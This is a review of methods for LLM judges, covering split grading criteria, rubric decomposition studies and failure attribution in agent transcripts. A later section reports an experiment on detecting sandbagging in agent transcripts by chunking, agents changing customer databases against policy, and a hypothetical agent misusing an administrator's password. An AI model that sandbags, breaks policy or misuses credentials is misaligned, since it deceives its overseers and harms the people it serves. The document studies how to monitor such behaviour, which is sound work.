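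Newer judges may do much better on whole texts. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models sets of contradictory statements about objects' positions. GPT-4o pointed out the contradiction in 15% of 380 cases, while o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so in 99%. That task is far simpler than comparing a summary with a book, but the gap is large enough that MontageLie's figures for whole-text judges may not apply to current reasoning models.

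## Splitting the grading criteria instead of the output

Order, emphasis and relevance are properties of the whole text, so a judge has to read all of it to grade them. The judge can still give separate verdicts if the evaluator splits the criteria, for example by asking whether the Varga biography explains why she matters and, separately, whether its emphasis is fair.

If the judge answers narrow questions, it doesn't have to merge several qualities into one number. A judge that gives a single score from 1 to 5 might give a 3 both to a well-organised biography full of wrong dates and to an accurate one in a confusing order. With separate answers about accuracy and organisation, the evaluator can tell the two apart and decide how much each quality counts.

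Even with split criteria, the judge still has the entire output in its context, so length and distracting material can affect every answer. A question specifies what to look for in a 12,000-token report, but not where. A question such as "Are all the dates right?" also still produces one verdict on several facts.

### From an instruction to a list of questions

Many of these methods take their scoring rule from InFoBench, a test of how well models follow instructions. As Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prosa*, InFoBench breaks each instruction into requirements that a response either meets or fails. The score is

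(number of requirements met) / (total number of requirements).

In *Prosa*'s version, the count covers the whole benchmark, so a prompt with 20 requirements has ten times the weight of a prompt with two. FActScore gives every prompt the same weight.

BinEval, which Cho, Chawla and colleagues (2026) present in *Ask, Don't Judge*, extends the idea to qualities such as coherence and fluency. NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a summary of the paper, describes these steps:

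1. A model reads the description of the task and writes out each expectation in it as an explicit requirement.
2. The model turns each requirement into yes-or-no questions and groups them by quality.
3. The judge answers each question independently, with the source and the output in view.
4. A program computes the share of "yes" answers for each quality and for all the questions together.

If Q is the set of questions about one quality, and f(q) is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the score for that quality is

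S = (1/|Q|) Σ f(q).

Four "yes" answers to five questions about coherence give a score of 0.8, or 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The overall score weights each criterion by its number of questions, even if nobody intended that. If the model writes eight questions about consistency and two about fluency, consistency determines 80% of it.

Cho and colleagues compared BinEval with two earlier methods. G-Eval has a model reason step by step and then score each quality, while UniEval asks one yes-or-no question per quality. On SummEval, a set of summaries that people rated on four qualities, BinEval with Claude as the judge had the highest average rank correlation with the human ratings (0.563). It had the highest correlations for coherence, consistency and fluency, but G-Eval with GPT-4 did better on relevance. BinEval also had the best average on dialogue responses. On QAGS, which tests whether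 summaries are faithful to their sources, it beat G-Eval only narrowly.

Those figures compare results from Claude with results from GPT-4, so some of BinEval's advantage may come from the model. The model probably doesn't explain all of it, because NotesByLex reports that BinEval also beat both methods with a weaker model, gpt-oss. UniEval's correlation with the human fluency ratings was close to zero in that comparison, which suggests that one question per quality can be too coarse.

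Relevance may be hard to split because it depends on which parts of the source matter most, and a summary can pass several small checks while missing the main point. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software framework for grading with rubrics, reports a similar divide. Two judges applied 931 criteria to AI-written research reports. They disagreed on 28% of verdicts about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth.

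Even concrete questions can be difficult for an LLM judge. Rao and Callison-Burch also had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether students' chemistry answers met each item in a marking scheme. It matched the human grader on 78.0% of the decisions, and 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. A small model that other researchers had trained for the task reached 86.8%.

### Questions from a trusted answer or from past mistakes

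The same questions about coherence can be used to grade any summary, but an answer to a legal question has to be graded against requirements specific to that question. DeCE, the method in *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025), takes these requirements from an answer written by legal experts. A model turns the part of the expert answer marked as required information into criteria, and the judge checks whether the response meets each one. The resulting score measures coverage, much as splitting the reference does.

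DeCE measures precision separately by splitting the response into its own statements and legal citations, then checking each against the full expert answer. It is therefore a hybrid of splitting the criteria and splitting the output. In the paper's example, the expert answer supports four of the response's six elements, so precision P is 0.67. The response meets three of four criteria, so coverage R is 0.75. Yu and colleagues combine them as

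F2 = 5PR / (4P + R),

which gives more weight to coverage and comes to 0.73 here. They chose this weighting partly because a response can cite valid cases that the expert answer doesn't mention, which makes precision less reliable.

The test used US legal questions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Experts scored 100 responses for comparison, one expert per response.

| Method | Correlation with the experts' F2 |
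|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.78 |
| GPTScore, with separate scores for precision and coverage | 0.48 |
| G-Eval, with separate scores for precision and coverage | 0.42 |
| RAGChecker, which splits both texts into claims | 0.38 |
| One score from 0 to 4 | 0.35 |

The gap between 0.78 and 0.35 exaggerates the benefit of splitting. The experts also scored coverage and precision separately, so their F2 has the same form as DeCE's score, while the single score covers both qualities at once. The comparison with G-Eval and GPTScore is fairer because both also reported precision and coverage and received the expert answer. DeCE's lead over them suggests that writing criteria for each question helps.

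The criteria themselves needed little correction. Experts reviewed all 979 of them, revised 12%, discarded 0.7% and added a further 2%.

*SESSE* (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026) builds its questions from the judge's own mistakes, so it needs no expert answer. The judge first picks the better response in 1,985 labelled pairs. It then writes questions based on the pairs it got wrong, such as "If the user wants code, which response handles errors better?" A program groups similar questions into clusters and keeps a varied selection. For each new pair, the judge chooses the clusters that apply and answers their questions with A, B or "not applicable". The response with more votes wins.

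On 1,000 new pairs, this was no more accurate than asking each judge once which response was better. The accuracy columns leave out pairs where the votes tied.

| Judge | One overall choice | SESSE | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |

The losses for the two weaker judges were statistically significant. Leaving out ties also favors SESSE, because the ordinary judge was right on about two thirds of the tied pairs. If each tie counts as half a correct answer, SESSE's accuracy with Qwen is 62.8%, compared with 69.1% for one overall choice on each pair. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures are 91.8% and 93.6%.

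These averages combine large gains and large losses. On one set of requests that a model should refuse, the questions raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 75.9% to 91.5%. On a set of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, its accuracy fell by more than a quarter because the judge wrongly selected safety questions. Such a list of votes can help a developer find out why a judge fails, but with ten questions per cluster, SESSE needs about 282 calls for each pair. Two questions per cluster were enough for the strongest judge.

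### RAND's test of five methods

The research organisation RAND ran a broader comparison, which Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) report in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. They tested five ways of having a model score a response:

- Single rubric: the judge receives the original rubric in one prompt and returns one score.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in a more detailed and structured form.
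- List of items: the judge checks each item of a technical marking scheme in a separate call, and a program adds up the points.
- Criteria decomposition: a model splits a general rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program gives each a weight.
- Prompt optimisation: a tool called DSPy rewrites the instructions to reduce the error on practice examples.

Experts had already graded all four sets of material. The RAND team used 235 school essays from PERSUADE, scored from 1 to 6. HarmBench contains 596 responses to harmful requests, scored from 0 to 3 by how fully the model complied. BioTAQ has 48 biology answers with marking schemes of 1 to 22 items. TwistDNA has 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA, scored from 0 to 6.

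The error is the average absolute difference between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a fraction of the scale. On PERSUADE, an error of 0.1 means half a point. Each cell below gives the error with the single rubric, then the error with split criteria. The rubric is split into weighted subcriteria for PERSUADE and HarmBench, and into single items for BioTAQ and TwistDNA.

| Judge | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
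|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 / 0.136 | 0.098 / 0.235 | 0.120 / 0.144 | 0.038 / 0.086 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 / 0.142 | 0.114 / 0.218 | 0.152 / 0.136 | 0.041 / 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 / 0.155 | 0.105 / 0.196 | 0.131 / 0.146 | 0.045 / 0.076 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 / 0.167 | 0.146 / 0.251 | 0.175 / 0.148 | 0.105 / 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 / 0.180 | 0.133 / 0.387 | 0.263 / 0.155 | 0.060 / 0.081 |

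Weighted subcriteria did worse than the single rubric in all ten comparisons, though the difference was negligible for GPT-4.1 on the essays. On HarmBench, the subcriteria roughly doubled the error for most judges and nearly tripled it for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Grading item by item helped the three smaller models on BioTAQ, Claude 3.5 Haiku most, but not GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. The method's error also tended to be lower for longer lists, although very few answers had the longest lists. But the smaller models graded worse item by item on TwistDNA, so model size cannot be the whole explanation.

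The other two methods rarely helped. Metaprompting had a higher error than the single rubric in 16 of the 20 combinations of judge and benchmark, and prompt optimisation did in 19. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. On the essays, GPT-4.1 with this rubric was significantly more accurate than three people without expertise in writing.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the explanation is how the RAND team chose the weights. Because expert grades are scarce, the team fitted the weights to 85 synthetic examples instead. GPT-4.1 wrote each example to match a target score, and the team kept it only if o4-mini gave it the same score. With the team's structure for PERSUADE, GPT-4.1 mini's error was 0.090 on the synthetic essays but 0.142 on the real ones. Dev and colleagues suspect overfitting to the synthetic data. Real essays may also be harder to grade by any method,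 but the team did not report the single rubric's error on the synthetic set, which would help test this. Either way, the result is stronger evidence against these weights than against splitting criteria in general.

How the experts scored also affects the comparison. PERSUADE's graders read each essay and gave it one overall score, so a judge that does the same has an advantage over a weighted sum. HarmBench's scale adds up three people's yes-or-no votes. A response that all three called harmful gets the top score, but a judge that accepts seven of nine equally weighted subcriteria gives it only 0.78 of the maximum. This is an error of 0.22, even though the judge recognised the response as harmful. If the votes on most responses were unanimous, this could explain much of the doubled error.

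By contrast, the legal experts in the DeCE study scored responses in the same parts as DeCE did. BioTAQ's marking scheme also awards one point per item, which may be why splitting worked better there than on RAND's other three benchmarks. But splitting the criteria the way the labels were split doesn't guarantee better grading, since GPT-4.1 still did slightly better on BioTAQ with the whole scheme in one prompt.

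The studies also define success differently. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) tested a method that grades search results separately on exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit, then combines the grades. The method gave higher ratings than people did but ranked the search systems in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. RAND's measure would have penalised the inflated ratings, but rank correlation does not.

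*Prosa* measures whether judges agree with one another. Three judges scored 16 models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When each judge gave overall scores from 1 to 10, the two judges that differed most placed only 7 of the 16 models at the same rank. With yes-or-no criteria, about 13 per conversation, they agreed on the rank of 14 models. Malaquias Junior and colleagues then removed criteria that every model passed or every model failed, that gave unstable verdicts, or that ran against the overall ranking. After that, all three judges ranked all 16 models the same.

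Some of that agreement follows from the design, because the judges share a list of criteria that defines a good answer in advance. If the list is biased, all the judges' scores will reflect that bias. GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria after seeing sample answers from itself and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the models being ranked. The ranking may still be right, but without human scores, the judges' agreement isn't enough to show that.

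RAND's results may also not apply to current judges. The team left out models that reason at length before answering, because they are expensive and their scores are harder to reproduce. Such a model can work through a rubric point by point in a single call, which might reduce the benefit of splitting. SESSE's results are little help here, because its strongest judge lost the least from splitting, but the smaller models gained the most on BioTAQ.

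SESSE's losses are more likely to come from how it combines votes than from weak judges writing bad questions. A majority of votes on separate qualities need not match a person's overall preference, whereas the items in a marking scheme add up to the correct score by definition. Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef tested the effect of question quality by giving Qwen questions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Qwen's best accuracy stayed at 66.3%.

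### One call for all the criteria, or one call each

A judge can still score split criteria in a single call. *Prosa*'s judges answered the whole list for a response at once, while *Autorubric* sends each criterion in its own call by default. Rao and Callison-Burch chose separate calls to stop judges from mixing up criteria and to reduce halo effects. Later tests in 2026 compared the two methods on the same criteria and give little reason to expect separate calls to produce more accurate verdicts.

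One of these tests is in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, by the same two researchers. Three judges graded nine sets of human-labelled texts, both with all the criteria in one call and with a separate call for each criterion. The study mainly compared these judges with cheaper classifiers, and it reached the same conclusions either way. Separate calls multiplied the number of requests by the number of criteria, but the cost rose by a much smaller factor.

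*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, found that scoring each criterion in a separate call hurt accuracy more when judges had to give reasons. Across twelve judges, separate calls lowered average macro-F1 by 0.2 points when judges gave only verdicts and by 3.0 points when they also gave reasons. Asking for reasons raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points in joint calls but lowered it by 1.5 in separate calls, with the largest drop on truthfulness. *Autorubric* uses separate calls and requires an explanation by default, the combination with the lowest macro-F1 in this test.

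Individual verdicts can change considerably when a judge scores criteria separately instead of together, even if average accuracy changes little. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared joint and separate verdicts on medical conversations with up to ten criteria each. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of the criteria, but at least one verdict changed in 64% of the conversations. Random variation explains little of this, because repeated runs of the same arrangement agreed at least 98% of the time.

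The paper's remedy is to train a model to give the same verdicts when it judges the criteria together as when it judges them separately. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of scientific answers that received identical scores both ways from 22% to 59%. The training uses the separate verdicts as its standard, and the tests measured consistency and agreement with other models' verdicts, so they don't show that the trained judge agrees more closely with people.

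Another weakness of joint calls is that the order of the criteria affects the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order in prompts with four or six criteria and found a significant effect in 58 of 60 tests. An evaluator can vary the order between runs and average the results, though each extra run reduces the savings from grading jointly. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges on material that includes images, found that joint grading affected four leading models unevenly.

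Joint calls save more money as outputs get longer. Suppose a judge applies ten criteria of 50 tokens each to a report of 12,000 tokens. A joint call uses 12,500 input tokens, while ten separate calls use 120,500 in total. Prompt caching, which lets a provider charge less for text it has just processed, can offset part of the extra cost.

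## Splitting agent transcripts and reasoning traces

An AI agent works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a web search, and a tool carries it out. The result enters the agent's context before the agent chooses its next action. The transcript is the log of this process. Most of it is usually web pages, files and error messages, so the agent's own words are a small part of what a judge reads. The steps also depend on one another far more than the sentences of an essay do.

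Suppose an agent is writing the Varga biography. At step 4 it opens a page about a different Ilona Varga, at step 9 it notes that she retired in 1980, and at step 15 it puts that date in the biography. Steps 9 and 15 look fine to anyone who hasn't seen step 4. A splitter can rewrite a claim to stand alone, but doing that for step 9 would require retelling much of the run.

### Four ways to divide a transcript

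The table shows what a judge has in its context when it rules on step 9 of a 16-step run.

| Division | What the judge sees | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Step 9 | Where the date came from |
| Fixed runs of eight steps | Steps 9 to 16 | Where the date came from, though it sees the agent use it |
| Growing prefix | Steps 1 to 9 | Whether the agent corrects the date later |
| Search by halves | Steps 1 to 16, then the half it picks, then half of that | After each pick, anything in the half it rejected |

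These methods use very different numbers of input tokens. If a log has T steps of m tokens each, judging single steps or fixed runs of steps takes about mT input tokens in total. A binary search takes m(T + T/2 + T/4 + …), which is less than 2mT. Judging a growing prefix takes mT(T + 1)/2, because every call repeats all the earlier steps. For 50 steps of 400 tokens, the totals are 20,000, under 40,000 and 510,000 tokens, respectively. Prompt caching and stopping early both reduce the last figure.

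The choice also arises when a judge must approve actions before the agent takes them. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, a preregistered study of six judges, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) report that judges who reviewed more planned actions per call caught more bad actions but also wrongly rejected more good ones, largely because they didn't see the intermediate results during batch review.

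### Grading the steps of a reasoning trace

Researchers graded steps in mathematics before they graded them in agent transcripts. A reasoning trace is the working a model writes out before its answer, and a grader can check either the answer or each line of the trace.

In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared two graders in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. One was trained on whether each solution reached the right final answer, and the other on human labels for individual steps. The second grader estimated the probability that each step was correct, given the problem and the steps so far, and multiplied these estimates to score the solution. For each test problem, each grader then picked the attempt it scored highest out of 1,860. The grader trained on steps picked an attempt with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final answers.

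The two graders were trained on different sets of solutions, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the unit. In a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both, the grader trained on step labels also did better. This is probably partly because some solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and a grader trained on answers learns to approve of them. But both experiments concern how to train a grader, so they don't show whether a general LLM judge does better when asked about one step at a time.

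Later, Math-Shepherd made step labels cheaper by generating them automatically, and ProcessBench tested the harder skill of finding the earliest wrong step in a solution or confirming that there is none. That skill is closer to what someone debugging a system needs.

An agent can take bad steps and still reach the right answer, which makes those steps easy to miss. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites research in which judges found only 45% of the defects in transcripts whose final answer was correct. It also cites a study of simulated airline customer service in which 8% to 17% of the actions that changed the database broke the airline's policy, even though the database ended up in the right state.

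### Naming the agent and the step at fault

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the search for the faulty step to teams of agents. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several agents take turns. Of these logs, 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and have 5 to 130 steps.

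A log may contain several mistakes, and only some of them matter. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned failure into success. Let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run τ with step t corrected. The step to find is

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 },

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at t*. Three experts chose these steps by reading the logs. It took them 84 hours in all, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

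GPT-4o then judged the same logs in three ways. In the first, it read the whole log and named the agent and the step. In the second, it read the log step by step, with the earlier steps in view, and stopped at the first step it labeled a mistake. In the third, it picked the half of the log more likely to contain the mistake, then split that half again, until one step was left. The table gives the percentage of its answers that matched the experts', averaged over prompts that included the correct answer to the task and prompts that didn't.

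| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 52.7 | 54.3 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| Step by step | 30.6 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Search by halves | 37.1 | 44.0 | 20.3 | 6.9 |
| Random choice | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |

Reading the whole log at once was much better for identifying the agent at fault, while reading step by step was better for identifying the faulty step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because blaming an agent requires comparing the behaviour of several, while finding one step requires retrieval from a long log, which language models do badly. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which reason before answering, showed the same pattern on the long logs.

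The result for agents is solid, but the result for steps is fragile. On the long logs, step-by-step reading found the correct step in about two more of the 58 logs than whole-log reading did. On the short logs, when the judge did not have the correct answer, step-by-step reading found the step 15.3% of the time, less often than random choice would.

The two sequential methods are unreliable partly because a single wrong judgment can make them stop at the wrong step. If a judge checks steps in order and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, it will reach step 30 only 41% of the time, because any false alarm ends the search. In a binary search through 128 steps, the judge has to pick the correct half seven times in a row. If each pick is right 85% of the time, it finds the correct step 32% of the time.

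The whole-log judge came within five steps of the experts' choice in 43% of the long logs, against 34% for step-by-step reading, and it was already ahead when answers could be off by up to two steps. A developer who is going to read the nearby steps anyway may prefer the whole-log judge, which also used about 17,000 tokens per long log, compared with 88,000 for step-by-step reading. In the longest logs, of 93 steps or more, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

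Zhang and colleagues also combined the two approaches. The judge first read the whole log to name an agent, then went through only that agent's actions step by step. On the long logs, this raised step-level accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3% and used 149,000 tokens.

### Whether the pattern has held

Newer judges are much better at this task. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, on part of Who&When. The models named the right step in 43% to 52% of the short logs and 25% to 39% of the long ones.

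The best evidence on the pattern comes from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), which reran the three methods with current models and added LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the judge. A2P and CORRECT also start from the whole log. A2P guides the judge through a causal analysis, and CORRECT supplies patterns from past errors.

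| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: step | Tokens | LongRCA: agent | LongRCA: step | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 60.3% | 17.4% | 8,400 | 42.0% | 1.4% | 52,800 |
| Step by step | 45.1% | 28.8% | 111,100 | 33.4% | 7.6% | 950,000 |
| Search by halves | 41.3% | 7.1% | 14,700 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 130,400 |
| A2P | 60.9% | 37.5% | 8,300 | 46.5% | 13.5% | 53,600 |
| CORRECT | 57.1% | 41.3% | 22,700 | 49.7% | 18.9% | 114,500 |

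The first two rows repeat the 2025 pattern. The last two suggest that much of the whole-log judge's weakness on steps came from a bare prompt. A2P beat step-by-step reading on both questions and both benchmarks, using less than a tenth of the tokens. These three methods ranked in the same order with GLM-5.3-Flash. A better prompt might also improve step-by-step reading, but this comparison did not test that.

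The pattern does not hold on a second new benchmark, TraceElephant, even with plain prompts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that Who&When logs leave out too much, because they record what each agent wrote but not the context it had at the time. By their count, developers could not reliably attribute the failure in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. TraceElephant has 220 failed runs with full inputs, prompts and tool records. When the judge also had the correct answer, whole-log reading found the faulty step in 28.1% of runs, step-by-step reading in 16.7% and search by halves in 12.9%. Whole-log reading also identified the responsible agent slightly more often than step-by-step reading, at 62.2% against 60.9%.

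Chen and colleagues suspect that the growing prefix overwhelms the judge because their runs have more steps. The number of steps can't fully explain the result, because whole-log reading also won on their Magentic-One runs, which average 29.3 model calls, compared with 28.8 for those in Who&When. The full inputs probably matter more, because each one repeats much of the history and so the prefix grows very quickly. When they removed the inputs and the descriptions of the system, the whole-log judge's step-level accuracy fell from 28% to 16%, close to the Who&When figures.

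Their definition of the faulty step also differs. If an agent invents a fact and a later agent has the job of checking it, the checker's step counts as the faulty one, because the run could still have succeeded until then. A judge that stops at the first mistake it sees will get such cases wrong.

Small judges don't follow the pattern consistently either. Zheng and colleagues tested seven models with at most 7 billion parameters. On short logs, six of the seven found the step more often when they read the whole log at once. On long logs, three models did better reading step by step and three did equally well either way, but the test had so few long logs that one more correct answer raises a score by 3.6 points.

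The same researchers found that these models' internal activations hold more information about the failure than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier on the activations at the end of each step, which can reflect only the log up to that point. With Qwen 7B, the classifier identified the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. It was trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned where failures tend to occur. Still, the result suggests that a growing prefix often contains enough evidence to identify the step, and that the difficulty is getting the model to report it.

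All these scores depend on each log having one correct answer for the step that caused the failure, which is doubtful. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16% were marked by all three and 56% by only one. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, for instance, while another accepts an attempt to write code. A benchmark with a single label per log counts some reasonable answers as wrong, so low scores on the step are partly due to the labels. The study tested only whole-log reading, so it is unclear whether the choice of method would matter less with labels that allow more than one step.

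### Chunks and hidden misbehaviour

A safety team often only needs to know whether an agent misbehaved anywhere in a transcript, not at which step. It can split the transcript into chunks, have the judge score each one, and take the worst score.

A small 2026 experiment tried this on MALT, a collection of agent transcripts from the evaluation organisation METR. The aim was to detect sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The experiment used 553 transcripts, 293 of them harmless, with lengths of up to 150,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 mini scored each transcript from 0 to 100, once as a whole and once in chunks of 20 messages. In the chunked version, the highest chunk score became the transcript's score. The threshold for detection was 50.

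| Kind of sandbagging | Share of the whole-transcript judge's misses that chunking caught |
|---|---|
| Solving only part of the problem | about 93% |
| Pretending to be a weaker model | about 86% |
| Refusing to do the task | about 45% |
| Sabotaging the task | a marginal share |
| Reasoning about needless aspects of the task | none (both methods missed all 53 cases) |
| Giving up early | none (both methods missed all 17 cases) |

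The whole-transcript judge did better on only one of the 553 samples. Its input was well within the model's limit of a million tokens, and the model has a perfect record at finding a planted fact in inputs of that length, so recognising a pattern of behaviour is evidently a different task from finding a sentence. One plausible explanation is that the first three kinds of sandbagging show up in a short stretch of messages, which a chunk isolates, but the experiment did not measure this.

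The maximum rule normally increases false alarms, but the chunked judge raised none on the 293 harmless transcripts, perhaps because it gave nearly every chunk a score close to 0 or 100. With a sample of this size, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%.

The test used one small judge, one chunk size and one threshold, and no stronger model read the whole transcripts for comparison. Almost all the sandbagging came from models instructed to do it. The only spontaneous kind was giving up early, which neither method ever detected. The gains are large enough to justify trying chunks on other data, but they are little evidence of how well the method would catch a model that sandbags on its own initiative.

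Some questions about a transcript don't need a model. Im recorded 2,160 simulated customer service episodes, and human annotators confirmed that the agent had changed the database against policy in 11 of them. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation it should have refused to cancel, and the conversation ended politely. An LLM judge passed 10 or 11 of these 11 episodes, depending on the prompt, and a stronger judge passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes.

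A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. The rule uses the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was called for, and a company rarely has such a key for real customers. The result still shows the value of extracting the few actions with lasting consequences and checking them separately from the surrounding conversation.

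### How current tools divide long logs

Tools for analysing transcripts mostly split them for practical reasons. One such tool is Meridian Labs' Inspect Scout, and METR's *Running Scout Scans* explains how to run it over evaluation transcripts to look for sandbagging, reward hacking and broken test environments.

Scout can divide a run by agent. If a coding agent hands work to three helpers, the judge reads the main thread and each helper's thread separately. According to Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent*, Scout cuts a thread only when it exceeds the judge's context window. Each segment fits within 80% of the window, and the judge reads it with the same question and without seeing the others. Meridian Labs (2026) added this automatic cutting in March. A judge with a million-token window would read every transcript in the MALT experiment whole, so users who want the benefit of small chunks have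 to request them, for example by setting a smaller window.

By default, a transcript gets a "yes" on a yes-or-no question if any segment does, but numerical scores are averaged across segments. If one of ten segments scores 90 for suspicious behaviour and the others score 0, the transcript scores 9. For single labels, the transcript gets the majority label, which can also hide something that happened once. Users can choose the maximum score instead, or have a model merge the findings.

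Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* describes an option to leave out tool calls and their output. This can make a transcript much shorter, but in the Varga run it would remove the page about the wrong woman, leaving the judge with no evidence of the mistake.

Docent, from the research lab Transluce, puts less emphasis on splitting. Transluce's *Reading Steps* explains that the judge sees every message by default. A user can instead select a slice, such as the three messages on either side of a known error, and the messages keep their original numbers so that citations still work. In a typical workflow from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the judge reads each transcript in a separate call, and another call groups the findings. For long material, Transluce suggests summarising each transcript, then grouping the summaries.

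### Evidence that no single chunk contains

Splitting fails when each piece looks innocent by itself. An agent might read an administrator's password at message 5, as part of a task that requires it, and use it at message 45 to open files unrelated to the task. A judge given messages 1 to 20 sees a permitted action, and a judge given messages 41 to 60 sees an agent log in and read files. Xu and colleagues call this loss task noise, and no rule for combining the two verdicts can recover it.

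Distance makes such cases hard even without splitting. In the Magentic-One runs in TraceElephant, a judge with the full log found the faulty step 52% of the time when it was in the last third of the run, but only 8% of the time when it was in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning error often stays invisible until something else goes wrong.

Overlapping chunks are the simplest remedy. If consecutive chunks share k messages, any two messages up to k apart appear together in at least one chunk. With chunks of 20 messages and an overlap of 10, a transcript of 200 messages needs 19 judge calls instead of 10. This overlap keeps related messages together if they are close to each other, but not if the agent sees a password and uses it 40 messages later.

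A running summary carries context further. After each chunk, a model updates a short account of the run so far, and the judge reads that account along with the next chunk. But the model has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. Im found a failure of this kind in safeguards that checked evidence before the agent could change a customer's data. The safeguards were given a digest of the conversation that left out the order's status and the customer's authentication, so they rejected valid requests.

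Another approach, Luo and colleagues' CoLFA, selects related steps instead of neighbouring ones. It works backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and looking for distinctive numbers, names or phrases that recur in different steps. In the Varga run, the year 1980 could link the wrong page, the note and the biography. In a single call, the judge then reads the selected steps in detail and a brief overview of the whole run.

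With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, CoLFA found the right step in 44.6% of the Who&When logs and 21.8% of the LongRCA runs. It was more accurate than every method in the table above and used fewer tokens. Giving the judge every step in the same format lowered these figures to 39.1% and 19.7%. Keeping the selected steps but removing the overview and the cross-references lowered them to 40.2% and 19.3%. But the judge can blame only a step that the program selected, so it may be unable to identify an error that leaves no distinctive trace in later steps.

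The judge can also look for evidence itself. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, running the judge as an agent that could open any record in the log raised step-level accuracy from 28.1% to 30.3%. Accuracy reached 33.3% when the judge could also rerun the system from a suspected step to see whether a change would have prevented the failure.
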